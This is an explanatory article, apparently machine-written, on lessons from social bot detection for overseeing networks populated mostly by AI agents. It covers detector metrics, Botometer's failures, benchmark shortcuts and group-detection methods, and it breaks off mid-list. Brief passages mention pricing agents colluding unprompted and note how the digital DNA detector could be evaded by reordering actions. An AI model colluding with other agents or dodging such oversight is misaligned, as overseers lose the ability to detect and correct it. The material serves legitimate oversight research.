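# Lessons from social bot detection for overseeing networks populated mostly by AI agents

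## What are social bots, coordinated inauthentic behavior and agent networks?

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part. Researchers have published methods for finding such accounts since January 2010, mostly on Twitter, and for much of that time platforms such as Facebook have also looked for groups of accounts that one party secretly controls. Both groups assumed a network made up mostly of people, with some machines among them. There are now forums, company systems and trial marketplaces in which nearly every participant is a program built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These networks need oversight too, and bot detection is an obvious place to look for relevant experience.

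### The main terms

There is no agreed definition of a social bot. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, a review of the field written before the 2020 US election, says that computer scientists tend to define bots by technical features such as activity level and degree of automation, while social scientists care more about their political and social effects. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) uses a fairly narrow definition: a program that posts and interacts with people while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". The broader definition (any account that software runs) also includes news feeds and customer-service responders, which mostly don't pretend to be anyone.

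Many accounts are cyborgs, run partly by a person and partly by a program. *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2012) describes an everyday case in which someone opens an account, sets a widget to post headlines from a favorite news channel, and occasionally writes a post personally. The paper's classifier labeled 53.2 percent of some 500,000 Twitter accounts human, 36.2 percent cyborg and 10.5 percent bot. If these labels are roughly right, cyborgs outnumbered bots by more than three to one.

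The operator of an account is the person or organization that runs it and can answer for it. When one operator's accounts pose as independent participants, they are called Sybil accounts, a term from computer security. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, distinguishes an entity, the actual party, from the identities it presents, which are all that others on the network can see. A system that guards against data loss by storing copies of a file with several strangers loses that protection if the strangers are all one entity. Douceur proved that unless a central authority vouches for identities, one entity can always present several, except under assumptions about everyone's computing resources that no large system would meet. Votes, reviews and follower counts have the same weakness, since they are useful only if they come from distinct entities.

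Coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB, is Facebook's term for groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. The wording of the definition has changed over the years, but fake accounts have remained central to it. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) ties enforcement to behavior rather than to who the actors are or what they say.

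An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that takes actions, such as posting or running commands, with little or no human input at each step. This definition is also contested. The Singapore regulator IMDA acknowledges this in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which instead lists features that agents commonly share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, uses similar criteria. It includes only systems that make consequential decisions without continuous user input and can break a high-level objective like "make money" into subgoals. A typical early Twitter bot posted scripted messages at scripted times, whereas an agent's operator may know only the goal in advance and find out about the steps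 afterwards.

### Automation, coordination, deception and harm

Discussions of bots tend to run four properties together. Some small invented cases pull them apart.

A weather bot posts the forecast for Leeds every morning, and its profile describes it as a bot. It is fully automated, but it is neither inauthentic nor coordinated with other accounts.

Coordination means accounts acting together more than chance and shared interests would produce. For example, the members of a fan club might agree to post the same hashtag at eight o'clock on the evening an album comes out, and do so openly and by hand. Political campaigns coordinate this way too. Shannon McGregor, a researcher quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, calls it "a routine campaign practice".

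An account can be deceptive without being automated or coordinated with others. For example, a paid troll might pose as an invented retired nurse with strong views on an election, working alone and typing every post from a single account. A perfect bot detector would correctly classify this account as human.

The members of a scam ring advertise flats they don't own and vouch for one another in the comments. They coordinate and deceive, perhaps without any software. Unlike in the other three cases, people lose their deposits.

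Bots can also cause harm without deceiving anyone. After the Boston marathon bombing in 2013, false accusations spread widely on Twitter, and Ferrara and colleagues attribute this mostly to bots that retweeted posts without checking them. Some of these bots may have been well-meant news aggregators.

CIB, in these terms, is coordination plus deception, whether or not it is automated. The role of harm in the definition has changed. The *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) from Meta, Facebook's parent company, limited CIB to efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, which would exclude a ring that only wants deposits. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, drops that condition and requires false identities and adversarial methods of evading detection or seeming authentic. Gleicher and Rodriguez had already written in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity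 from Facebook* (2018) that most of the inauthentic activity the company saw was spam, typically with a financial rather than a political motive.

### Three kinds of agent network

An agent network is any shared space where most participants are AI agents that can affect one another. Existing networks differ mainly in who owns the agents and how much the overseer can see.

One kind of agent network is a public forum, such as Moltbook, which opened in January 2026. Agents there post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that had been active by early October. The agents belong to thousands of strangers. Much like a researcher studying Twitter, an outside observer sees what the agents post but little of what their owners told them to do.

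Overseeing a company's fleet of agents on shared systems is very different. One organization owns the machines, so in principle it can read the agents' logs, limit their permissions and switch them off. The OpenAI agents that organized on a shared message board in July 2026 were a fleet of this kind. Even here, the number of agents makes oversight difficult. Microsoft can see more than 500,000 agents running in its own corporate environment, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents*, and the registry it sells for tracking agents has a category for "shadow agents", alongside those that carry an ID or that someone has registered. Companies also want their agents to cooperate, so evidence that two agents in a fleet are working together is not evidence that anything is wrong. IMDA describes setups in which a supervising agent calls on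 specialists, and others in which a swarm of agents works in parallel and passes tasks around.

Another kind of agent network is a market, where agents trade on behalf of different owners. In Anthropic's week-long trial, *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bargained for 69 employees over their unwanted belongings. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to the owners for approval. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents represent both customers and businesses. Participants in a market have conflicting interests by design. The operator of an open market would presumably see the offers and prices but not the private instructions behind them.

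### The overseer's four questions

The overseer is whoever is responsible for the shared space, such as a platform's safety staff, a company's security team or the host of a market. Each of them has to find out four things.

1. Who is behind this account? The answer is an operator, and a useful answer also covers which other accounts that operator runs.
2. Which accounts act together? Among people, close coordination usually means that somebody organized it. Agents may not need an organizer. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents from rival firms that watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, though nobody told them to collude.
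3. Is it harmful? The victims may be unable to say. In two of the four parallel runs of Project Deal, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model without telling them. The same broken bike, between the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet the participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed. An overseer who waits for complaints would have heard none about this.
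4. What can be done about it? Suspending an account, removing a whole group and cutting an agent's permissions are all possible responses. How well they work depends a good deal on the first question, since an operator with 500 accounts hardly notices the loss of one.

Most early research on bots addressed a fifth question, whether an account is run by a machine. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* recounts that detectors examined accounts one at a time and labeled each either bot or legitimate. The question was reasonable because a program that poses as a person on a network of people is already deceiving them, and software makes accounts cheap enough to use in bulk (fake followers sold for as little as $12 per thousand). Automation could therefore serve as a proxy for deception and coordination, which are harder to observe. It was never a very good proxy, because testing for it misses paid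 human trolls and flags automated weather accounts. The review urges researchers to measure inauthentic coordination instead of classifying individual accounts.

In an agent network, automation fails completely as a stand-in because nearly every account is automated. A perfect bot detector run on Moltbook would flag nearly all of them. About its only use there would be to find people posing as agents; De Marzo and colleagues mention a running debate about human presence on the site.

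### How to measure a detector's mistakes

Whatever question a detector addresses, the same few numbers describe how well it does. Suppose an overseer screens 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to scammers, and gets these results (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

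Recall is the share of the accounts being sought that the detector flagged, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flagged, 198 of 9,900, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that were flagged correctly. Despite the high recall and low false positive rate, precision is only 90 of 288, or about 31 percent, so more than two thirds of the accounts on the overseer's list are innocent.

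The culprit is the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is in the population searched. It is 1 percent in this example, and the innocent are so numerous that a small fraction of them outnumbers nearly all of the guilty. The general relation is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If scammers made up 10 percent of the accounts, the same detector would have a precision of 83 percent, and at 50 percent its precision would be 98 percent. Researchers often test detectors on sets of accounts in which the targets are far more common than in real life, so a detector's precision will be lower on a platform where the targets are rare. Chu and colleagues, for example, used a set of 2,000 humans, 2,000 bots and 2,000 cyborgs.

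Even a low error rate can also affect many people. Chu and colleagues' classifier mistook 27 of its 2,000 human accounts (1.4 percent) for cyborgs. Twitter had about 200 million users at the time. If a little over half of them were human, as the classifier's results suggested, the same error rate across the whole site would have mislabeled roughly one and a half million people. Ferrara and colleagues regard these as the worst errors for a platform that suspends the accounts it flags, because a company would rather miss a bot than shut out a real user.

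Many detectors produce a score instead of a verdict, and someone then picks the threshold above which an account is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but rather misleading as a guide to how they perform in use. The detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.94 if its only scores are "flag" and "no flag" and ties count as half.

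All of these measures assume that somebody knows the correct label for each account. Researchers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth, and for bots these have usually come from people reading accounts and judging them. Chu and colleagues typically read 60 or more tweets per account, looking for signs of original and specific thought. They excluded the accounts they could not decide on, so the classifier was not tested on the hardest cases.

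## How well could detectors tell bots from people?

For most of the 2010s, researchers looked for bots on Twitter one account at a time. The best-known tool was Botometer, which a group at Indiana University released in May 2014 as BotOrNot. Anyone with a Twitter account could use it for free, and it came to handle about a quarter of a million queries a day, according to a description quoted in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022). Its makers published how it worked and outsiders tested it many times, so there is an unusually good record of what it could and couldn't do.

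### How Botometer scored an account

The early versions worked like this:

1. Given an account's name, the program fetches up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mention it.
2. It turns this material into more than 1,000 numbers, known as features. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, list 1,150 of them. They cover the profile (the age of the account, the number of digits in its name), the accounts it deals with, the network of retweets and mentions around it, the timing of its posts, their wording and their emotional tone.
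3. A classifier takes in the features. The Indiana group had built it beforehand from labeled examples with a method called a random forest. This grows many decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account is less than a month old, and each learns from a different random part of the examples.
4. Every tree classifies the account as bot or human. The score is the share of trees that chose "bot".
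5. Whoever is using the tool picks a threshold, most often 0.5, and treats the accounts above it as bots.

Many of the features overlap because they are different statistics of the same thing. The gaps between tweets alone give eight features, including the minimum, maximum and median. Varol and colleagues found that the ten best features were enough for an AUROC of 0.9.

*Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) reports that users also very commonly misread the score. They took 0.8 to mean that 80 percent of accounts with that score were bots, when it meant only that 80 of the 100 trees had classified the account as a bot. Later versions of the website showed a scale from zero to five instead.

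Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) trained the *BotOrNot* classifier on 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. The bots came from a honeypot, a set of accounts that other researchers had put on Twitter as bait for spammers. They split the examples into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. The AUROC was 0.95, which they warned was probably too high because the examples were already several years old.

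Varol and colleagues collected some 14 million active English-language accounts, scored them all, and drew 300 from each tenth of the score range. Four volunteers helped label these 3,000 accounts, spending about 35 seconds on each. On the new labels, the classifier trained only on the honeypot accounts had an AUROC of 0.85. Retraining on old and new examples together brought the AUROC back to 0.94, but by then the classifier had been trained on accounts of the new kind. The labels were also somewhat unreliable, since two volunteers who looked at the same account agreed 75 percent of the time.

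### DARPA's bot-hunting contest

The most encouraging early result came from a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held in February and March 2015 (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016, *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge*). Six teams had four weeks to find 39 bots whose identities the organizers already knew. The teams didn't know how many bots there were. The bots came from an earlier competition on Twitter, where their designers had used them to promote vaccination among anti-vaccine activists. The organizers replayed the records of that competition in a simulated Twitter with 7,038 accounts and about 4 million tweets.

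Teams earned one point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found every bot also got a point for each day left in the contest.

| Team | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana University | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
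| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

The University of Southern California (USC) made no mistakes, but the company Sentimetrix finished six days sooner and won. These results are remarkable given that only 0.55 percent of the accounts were bots. A detector with a false positive rate of 2 percent would also have flagged about 140 accounts that weren't bots.

However, the top three teams started with too few examples of this sort of bot to train a classifier, so none of them found the bots just by running one over the accounts. Sentimetrix first found four bots by hand. The teams used clues such as a profile picture from a stock-photo library, or a photo of a bearded older man on an account named MaryJones17. Sentimetrix then looked for accounts that resembled or were linked to those four, reasoning that one program had probably produced many of the bots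 by varying a few settings. This search found 25 more. The company then trained a classifier and used it to find the last ten. USC used much the same method.

The contest server helped the teams by immediately scoring each guess, so every confirmed bot became a reliable new example. The teams also knew what the bots were talking about and which side they were on, and they had weeks to spend on about 7,000 accounts. A platform with hundreds of millions of users has none of these advantages. The contest showed that analysts with good software could find bots, but it didn't show that the software could find them alone.

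### Bots that passed for people

At about the same time, a research group in Italy came across bots that looked much more like people. One of the runners-up in Rome's 2013 mayoral election had hired a marketing firm that was running almost 1,000 automated accounts. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) reports that each account had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them genuine. The accounts tweeted a few times a day, mainly song titles, YouTube videos and quotations from famous people. But whenever the candidate posted a tweet, all of them retweeted it within minutes. Dozens of real people had tried to start conversations with them.

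The researchers called such accounts social spambots and found two more groups. One promoted Talnts, an app for hiring artists, and the other advertised products sold on Amazon. To establish which accounts were bots, they looked for behavior shared across accounts instead of judging each account on its own. They then checked how many of the accounts were still on Twitter after several years.

| Group | Accounts | Still on Twitter |
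|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 3,474 | 96.5% |
| Rome campaign bots | 994 | 95.2% |
| Talnts bots | 3,457 | 96.1% |
| Amazon bots | 467 | 99.6% |
| Older spambots, from 2009 | 1,000 | 88.9% |
| Bots posting scam links | 100 | 1.0% |
| Fake followers bought online | 3,351 | 25.4% |

Twitter had removed nearly all the scam-link bots and most of the fake followers, but the social spambots survived at about the same rate as real people's accounts. The spambots from 2009 survived at nearly that rate, which suggests that Twitter had trouble with older designs as well as the newest ones.

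People did no better. Cresci and colleagues paid 247 online workers to classify accounts as spambots or genuine. Three workers judged each account, and the majority decided. The workers were right about 91 percent of the older spambots and 92 percent of the genuine accounts, but only about 24 percent of the social spambots. The 91 percent partly results from the study's design, since workers had to pass a test containing older spambots before their answers counted. The 24 percent is harder to attribute to the design, because these workers had shown that they could recognize older spambots, yet they took more than 1,000 of the 1,393 social spambots for humans.

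BotOrNot had the same difficulty with the Rome accounts. On a test set of those bots and genuine users, it missed about four in five bots (a recall of 0.208) and flagged about 8 percent of the genuine users. Two methods that compared accounts with one another found over 90 percent of the same bots. BotOrNot's recall was 0.950 on the Amazon bots, so no single figure could describe how well it detected bots in general.

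Outside testers reached a similar conclusion in 2018. In a test by Echeverría and colleagues, whose results Ferrara reproduces, Botometer flagged 92 percent of the Rome accounts they sampled. But it flagged under 3 percent of the Bursty Bots, a botnet (a group of bots under common control), and under 8 percent of bots found by another detector, DeBot. Botometer may have been trained on the Rome accounts by then, since Cresci and colleagues had made their data public. This isn't certain, because Yang and colleagues list that data as training material only from version 3 onward, and Ferrara says the test used version 2. Ferrara reads the results favorably because Botometer did very well on most of the bot collections in the test. That is partly fair, but the Bursty Bots numbered about 500,000, and most of the collections it did well on had fewer than 1,000 bots.

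### Why the benchmark scores were so high

Meanwhile, researchers kept reporting near-perfect results for new detectors on the standard datasets. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They trained deliberately crude classifiers on the field's most widely used datasets. Each classifier was a single decision tree that classified an account using at most four yes-or-no questions.

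In 2017, Cresci and colleagues published a dataset that exposed the weakness of bot detectors. On that dataset, a single yes-or-no test was enough to classify accounts with an accuracy of 0.98, and the best neural network did only about two points better. One such test was whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". It worked because the genuine users came from a project on natural disasters, in which a program looked for people tweeting about earthquakes and replied with a question. Those who answered went into the dataset as certified humans. The test therefore recognized people from that project very well but would have been useless anywhere else.

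Other datasets had similar shortcuts. In the honeypot data that BotOrNot was first trained on, a decision tree two questions deep scored 0.91, largely by checking when the account had been created. The collectors began baiting spammers in December 2009, and nearly all the spam accounts they caught were new at the time. In a 2020 dataset, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account scored 0.82, about five points below the best published model. The dataset's creators had automatically labeled all verified accounts human.

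If these rules reflected real differences between bots and people, they would carry over from one dataset to another. Hays and colleagues tested this by training a random forest on all but one of the datasets and measuring its balanced accuracy on the one left out. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on bots and the accuracy on humans, so guessing gives 0.5. In seven of ten cases, the result was between 0.52 and 0.62. In the other three it was between 0.77 and 0.84, but those datasets shared accounts with the training data or were collected and labeled in similar ways.

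This test is limited evidence about Botometer, which used over 1,000 features. Hays and colleagues used only a few simple counts, such as followers and tweets, so that they would have the same features for every dataset. A model with more features might transfer better. But when Botometer's developers ran a similar experiment in 2020, classifiers often did poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. Some AUROCs were below 0.5, which means that what marked an account as a bot in one dataset tended to mark it as human in another.

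*Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) describes version 4 of Botometer, which has separate classifiers for six types of bot: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, astroturf accounts (which fake grassroots political support), financial bots and all other bots. The idea is that people behave in fairly similar ways, while each type of bot behaves unusually in its own way. According to Yang and colleagues, this design generalized better than a single random forest trained on all the data. Hays and colleagues doubted that it solved the problem of generalization. They found that simple rules could identify which dataset a bot came from even among bots of a single type, so a classifier for spammers, for example, may still mostly learn how particular researchers collected their spammers.

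### Members of Congress and other false positives

Besides missing bots, detectors can mistake people for bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) examined this second error in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. In April 2018 they ran Botometer on the accounts of members of the US Congress. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it classified 47 percent of them as bots.

When they repeated the test in May 2019, the figure was 0.4 percent. They suspected that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. Yang and colleagues' list of training sets is compatible with this, since a collection of celebrity accounts first appears in it with version 3. If that is the reason, we could infer little about other accounts from the improvement for Congress. In the same month, Botometer still misclassified 12 percent of Nobel laureates, 17.7 percent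 of Reuters journalists and 35.9 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed about 61 percent of the openly declared bots in the Botwiki collection.

Because lists of prominent people don't resemble the average user, Gallwitz and Kreil also examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in actual research. One study, by Keller and Klinger, reported that 9.9 percent of the followers of German political parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in May 2019 with the same threshold and got 51.8 percent. They checked 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and judged none of them to be a bot. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017. More than a fifth had tweeted exactly once, and Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum.

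In a study of vaccine discussions, Dunn and colleagues counted almost 198,000 accounts as bots. They shared their list with Gallwitz and Kreil, who checked 121 of the accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil found that 116 belonged to people or organizations and showed no signs of automation, while the other five were automated but harmless. Many of the people were doctors and scientists writing under their own names. At least two accounts were included in the study because they had retweeted an appeal to find a blood donor for a golden retriever, and the appeal contained the word "vaccinations".

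Even if all five automated accounts count as bots, precision in this sample was about 4 percent. Two other teams, neither of them critics of the field, got comparable results when they checked Botometer's output. One found no bots among the 29 accounts Botometer flagged in a debate about masks. The other found one bot among 68 flagged accounts, and it shared posts from a personal blog.

A careful bot in the vaccine sample might have fooled Gallwitz and Kreil, since the paid workers also checked accounts by hand and missed three quarters of the social spambots. But Gallwitz and Kreil looked much harder than the workers did, using tools that reveal odd timing, and in many cases they traced the person through an employer or university. Hidden bots seem very unlikely to bring the 4 percent anywhere near a respectable figure. Gallwitz and Kreil's broader claim, that they had yet to see one credible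 malicious social bot, is less secure. The Rome accounts seem to qualify, because they were automated, pretended to be people and served a political campaign.

### How the bot researchers replied

Cresci's group and two of Botometer's developers answered both critiques in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They accept that detectors generalize poorly and say that bot detection is nowhere near solved, but they dispute the conclusion that the field is therefore worthless.

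Botometer's developers argue that Gallwitz and Kreil should have tested the tool using its own definition of a bot, which includes any partly automated account. Gallwitz and Kreil instead counted as human accounts that automatically posted news headlines or copied posts from other apps, which the developers say inflated the number of false positives. The developers also argue that politicians and other public figures make a poor sample, because social media teams often run their accounts.

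This objection has some merit. In the German sample, for example, Gallwitz and Kreil counted a local party branch as a false alarm although it often cross-posted from Facebook and Instagram. But the objection doesn't apply to the vaccine sample, where they reported the automated accounts separately, or to a woman with one tweet to Microsoft.

The reply to Hays and colleagues is that their tests covered only supervised detectors, which learn from labeled examples. Other methods look for groups of accounts behaving alike and don't need labels. The reply's other objection is that Hays and colleagues attacked a straw man, since bot researchers had been publishing warnings about these weaknesses since 2013. That seems a little unfair, because Hays and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in the field don't consider the problem solved. They were worried about people outside the field, such as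 social scientists who used a detector to clean their data and assumed it was accurate.

Hays and colleagues blamed the flaws in the datasets on careless collection. Cresci, Yang and colleagues reply that bots come in botnets, whose accounts resemble one another because one operator made them for one purpose, so any collection of known bots will have peculiarities that a simple rule can exploit. A representative collection would need a random sample of all bots, including those nobody has found, and their operators are trying hard to keep them hidden. If this is right, better data collection would help somewhat, but no detector trained on known bots could be relied on to recognize unknown ones.

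They point to studies that led platforms to remove malicious accounts, and to cases where platforms independently removed accounts that researchers had already identified. Both sides give nearly the same advice, which is to check a sample of the flagged accounts by hand before believing the total. Yang and colleagues also advise against using a fixed threshold. They suggest comparing the full distributions of scores for two groups of accounts or, if a threshold is unavoidable, trying several to see whether the finding holds.

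### How many bots were on Twitter?

A low base rate also distorts bot counts. Suppose that 5 percent of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. It flags 475 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 people, so half of the 950 flagged accounts are people.

Anyone who estimates the number of bots by counting flags will get 950, or 9.5 percent of the accounts, which is almost double the true share. If the error rates are known, the count can be corrected:

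true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

In the example this gives (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.05, the correct answer. But the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the detector never flagged a person, the same 950 flags would mean that 10 percent of accounts were bots. If it flagged 9 percent of people, they would mean that about 0.6 percent were. To tell a site with many bots from one with hardly any, a researcher has to know the false positive rate on that site at that time to within a few percentage points.

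The share of fake accounts on Twitter became commercially important in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy the company for $44 billion. Twitter had been reporting that fewer than 5 percent of its users were fake or spam accounts. Musk put the deal on hold and said the share was at least 20 percent (Bloomberg News, *Twitter CEO tweets about spam accounts in apparent response to Elon Musk*, 2022). That August, he challenged Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, to a public debate about the figure. He also said the deal should go ahead on its original terms if Twitter explained how it sampled accounts and how it confirmed they were genuine (Fortune, 2022).

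The best-known outside estimate, from Varol and colleagues in 2017, was between the two: 9 to 15 percent of active accounts were bots. The difference between this estimate and Twitter's 5 percent doesn't show that either was wrong, because they measured different things.

Varol (2022) points out in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* that Twitter's figure referred to what the company called monetizable daily active users, and that Twitter applied its own criteria for what counted as a bot. Varol and colleagues had looked at English-language accounts that had tweeted at least 200 times in all and at least 90 times in the three months starting in October 2015. Someone who opened Twitter every day to read but never posted could count as a daily user but would not have been in their sample. They were also looking for automated accounts, including harmless ones, while Twitter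 was counting fake and spam accounts, some of which people run by hand. Given these differences and the years between the estimates, both could have been about right.

The range of 9 to 15 percent also understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only which examples the classifier learned from. The model trained on the old honeypot bots gave 9 percent, and the one trained on the volunteers' labels gave up to 15. Measured against those labels, the false positive rate was 15 percent. At that rate, the classifier would have flagged 15 percent of Twitter accounts even if none were bots. The rate across Twitter was probably different, because the volunteers' sample took equal numbers from every part of the score range and so contained far more doubtful accounts than Twitter as a whole. But nobody had measured the rate for the whole population, and the correction above is impossible without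 it. The estimate could also have been too low, since the volunteers may have mistaken sophisticated bots for people.

Other studies seemed to agree with the estimate, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Ferrara collected several and concluded that the estimates were reliable because they consistently put the share of spam accounts between about 9 and 21 percent. Most of these studies examined particular political arguments, where bots may well be more common than elsewhere, and several used Botometer or close relatives of it, so they may share its errors. Researchers also chose their own thresholds for the score at which an account counted as a bot. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), the source of the 21 percent figure, lowered the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.3, on the grounds that Botometer's scores had changed and bots had become more sophisticated. The scores in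 its data had some peaks around 0.3, so the choice will have made a considerable difference to the result.

Gallwitz and Kreil call the choice of detection threshold circular, because researchers who expect more bots set a lower threshold and therefore find more.

Botometer's developers did try to deal with the base rate. From version 3 the tool also reported a "complete automation probability", which they calculated with Bayes' theorem:

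P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score).

Here P(bot) is the prior, the chance that an account is a bot before anyone looks at its score. If a score is four times as common among bots as among people, an account with that score has an 80 percent chance of being a bot when the prior is 50 percent, a 41 percent chance when it is 15 percent, and a 17 percent chance when it is 5 percent. The developers set the prior at 15 percent, the top of the range from 2017. That was sensible for judging a single account, but it doesn't help estimate how many bots there are, because the calculation already assumes the share of accounts that are bots, and the assumed figure came from an earlier version of the same tool.

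During the dispute with Musk, two of Botometer's developers argued in *How many bots are on Twitter?* (Yang and Menczer, 2022) that the question missed the point and was hard to answer. They called estimating the percentage "a very difficult task" (quoted from the copy in The Quint). Only Twitter had the private account data needed to settle the matter, and even Twitter would have had to decide what to count.

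### The end of free data

Musk completed the purchase, and in 2023 the company, now called X, ended free access to its API, the interface that outside programs used to fetch tweets and profiles. This especially harmed bot research because so much of it studied Twitter. Botometer, for example, needed up to 200 tweets for every account it scored. Yang and colleagues report that many research projects had to stop or pause, including studies of spammers and social bots.

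Reddit also restricted free access, and Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow Facebook and Instagram. Cresci, Yang and colleagues observe in their reply that these changes hardly affected bot operators, who can run accounts through real or virtual phones without using the API. But researchers lost the means to watch bots, collect new examples and run any detector they built on many accounts, just as operators were starting to use language models.

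The European Union's Digital Services Act has restored some access by requiring large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request. TikTok, Meta and Google have set up programs for this. The final version of the reply, published in 2025, still described the access as far more limited than before, with opaque and strict application procedures. Newer networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky are much more open, but they have fewer users, and ground truth is difficult to establish there.

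The public datasets are also getting old. The newest of the eleven benchmark datasets that Hays and colleagues examined dates from 2020, so anyone training a detector on them in 2026 is using accounts that are at least six years old. Many of the bots in them date from the Rome mayoral election or earlier.

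## Why did detection move from single accounts to groups?

Paid workers who looked at the Rome campaign bots one at a time mostly took them for people, but the bots' synchronized retweets revealed them as a group. An operator can give a single bot a convincing photo, biography and posting history. But someone who runs a thousand bots wants them to work toward a shared goal, such as promoting a candidate, and that leaves the same traces on all of them. Cresci and colleagues concluded that a large enough group of bots will leave signs of automation, however sophisticated each bot is.

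Comparing accounts with one another also removes the need for labeled examples. Classifiers trained on known bots did badly on new kinds. A program that looks for unusually similar accounts could, in principle, find a kind of bot that nobody has seen before.

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* traces the change through 236 detectors published since 2010. Several teams independently began proposing group methods in 2012 and 2013, and in 2018 new group detectors outnumbered new single-account detectors for the first time. These figures count published methods, so they show what researchers were working on but not which methods worked.

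### Digital DNA

One of the group methods came from the researchers who had studied the Rome bots. *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016) introduced it as digital DNA, and Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *Social Fingerprinting*, described the full detector. It turns each account's history into a string of letters: A for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet, in the order in which the account posted them. A real string can have 3,200 letters. Here are three invented accounts with ten letters each:

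| Account | Digital DNA |
|---|---|
| P | ACTATTAATT |
| Q | TATTAATTAC |
| R | CAACATCCAT |

P and Q share an eight-letter run, TATTAATT, which ends P's string and begins Q's. R shares no run longer than two letters with either of them. So the longest run that at least two accounts share is eight letters, and the longest that all three share is two (AA, for example).

The detector does the same for thousands of accounts. It finds the longest run that at least two accounts share, then the longest that at least three share, and so on, and plots the lengths as a curve. The curve never rises as the number of accounts grows. It falls almost immediately for genuine users, because people tweet, reply and retweet in different orders. For the Rome and Amazon bots, it stayed high until nearly the whole group was included.

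In a mixed population, the curve tends to stay high and then drop steeply. The program finds the steepest drop and labels the accounts before it, which share the long run, as bots. In the example, the length drops from eight to two when the third account is added, so the program would flag P and Q.

Digital DNA in this form ignores what the accounts wrote and when they wrote it, so rewording the posts wouldn't help an operator avoid detection, but changing the order of actions would. If P had posted one extra reply in the middle of the shared run, its longest match with Q would have been four letters instead of eight.

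### Similarity networks

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a more general method, which can compare accounts by the web pages they share, their images, their retweets or even their usernames. It produces a similarity network, a graph that connects accounts whose behavior is unusually alike. With shared web pages, it works like this:

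1. Choose a trace that coordinated accounts would have in common and unrelated accounts mostly wouldn't. Here the trace is the set of pages an account shares.
2. Count how often each account shared each page. An account's list of counts is its vector. Leave out accounts that shared too few pages to judge.
3. Give rare pages more weight, since two accounts that share an obscure page are more suspicious than two that share a front-page story. The usual scheme, called TF-IDF, multiplies each count by log(number of accounts / number of accounts that shared the page).
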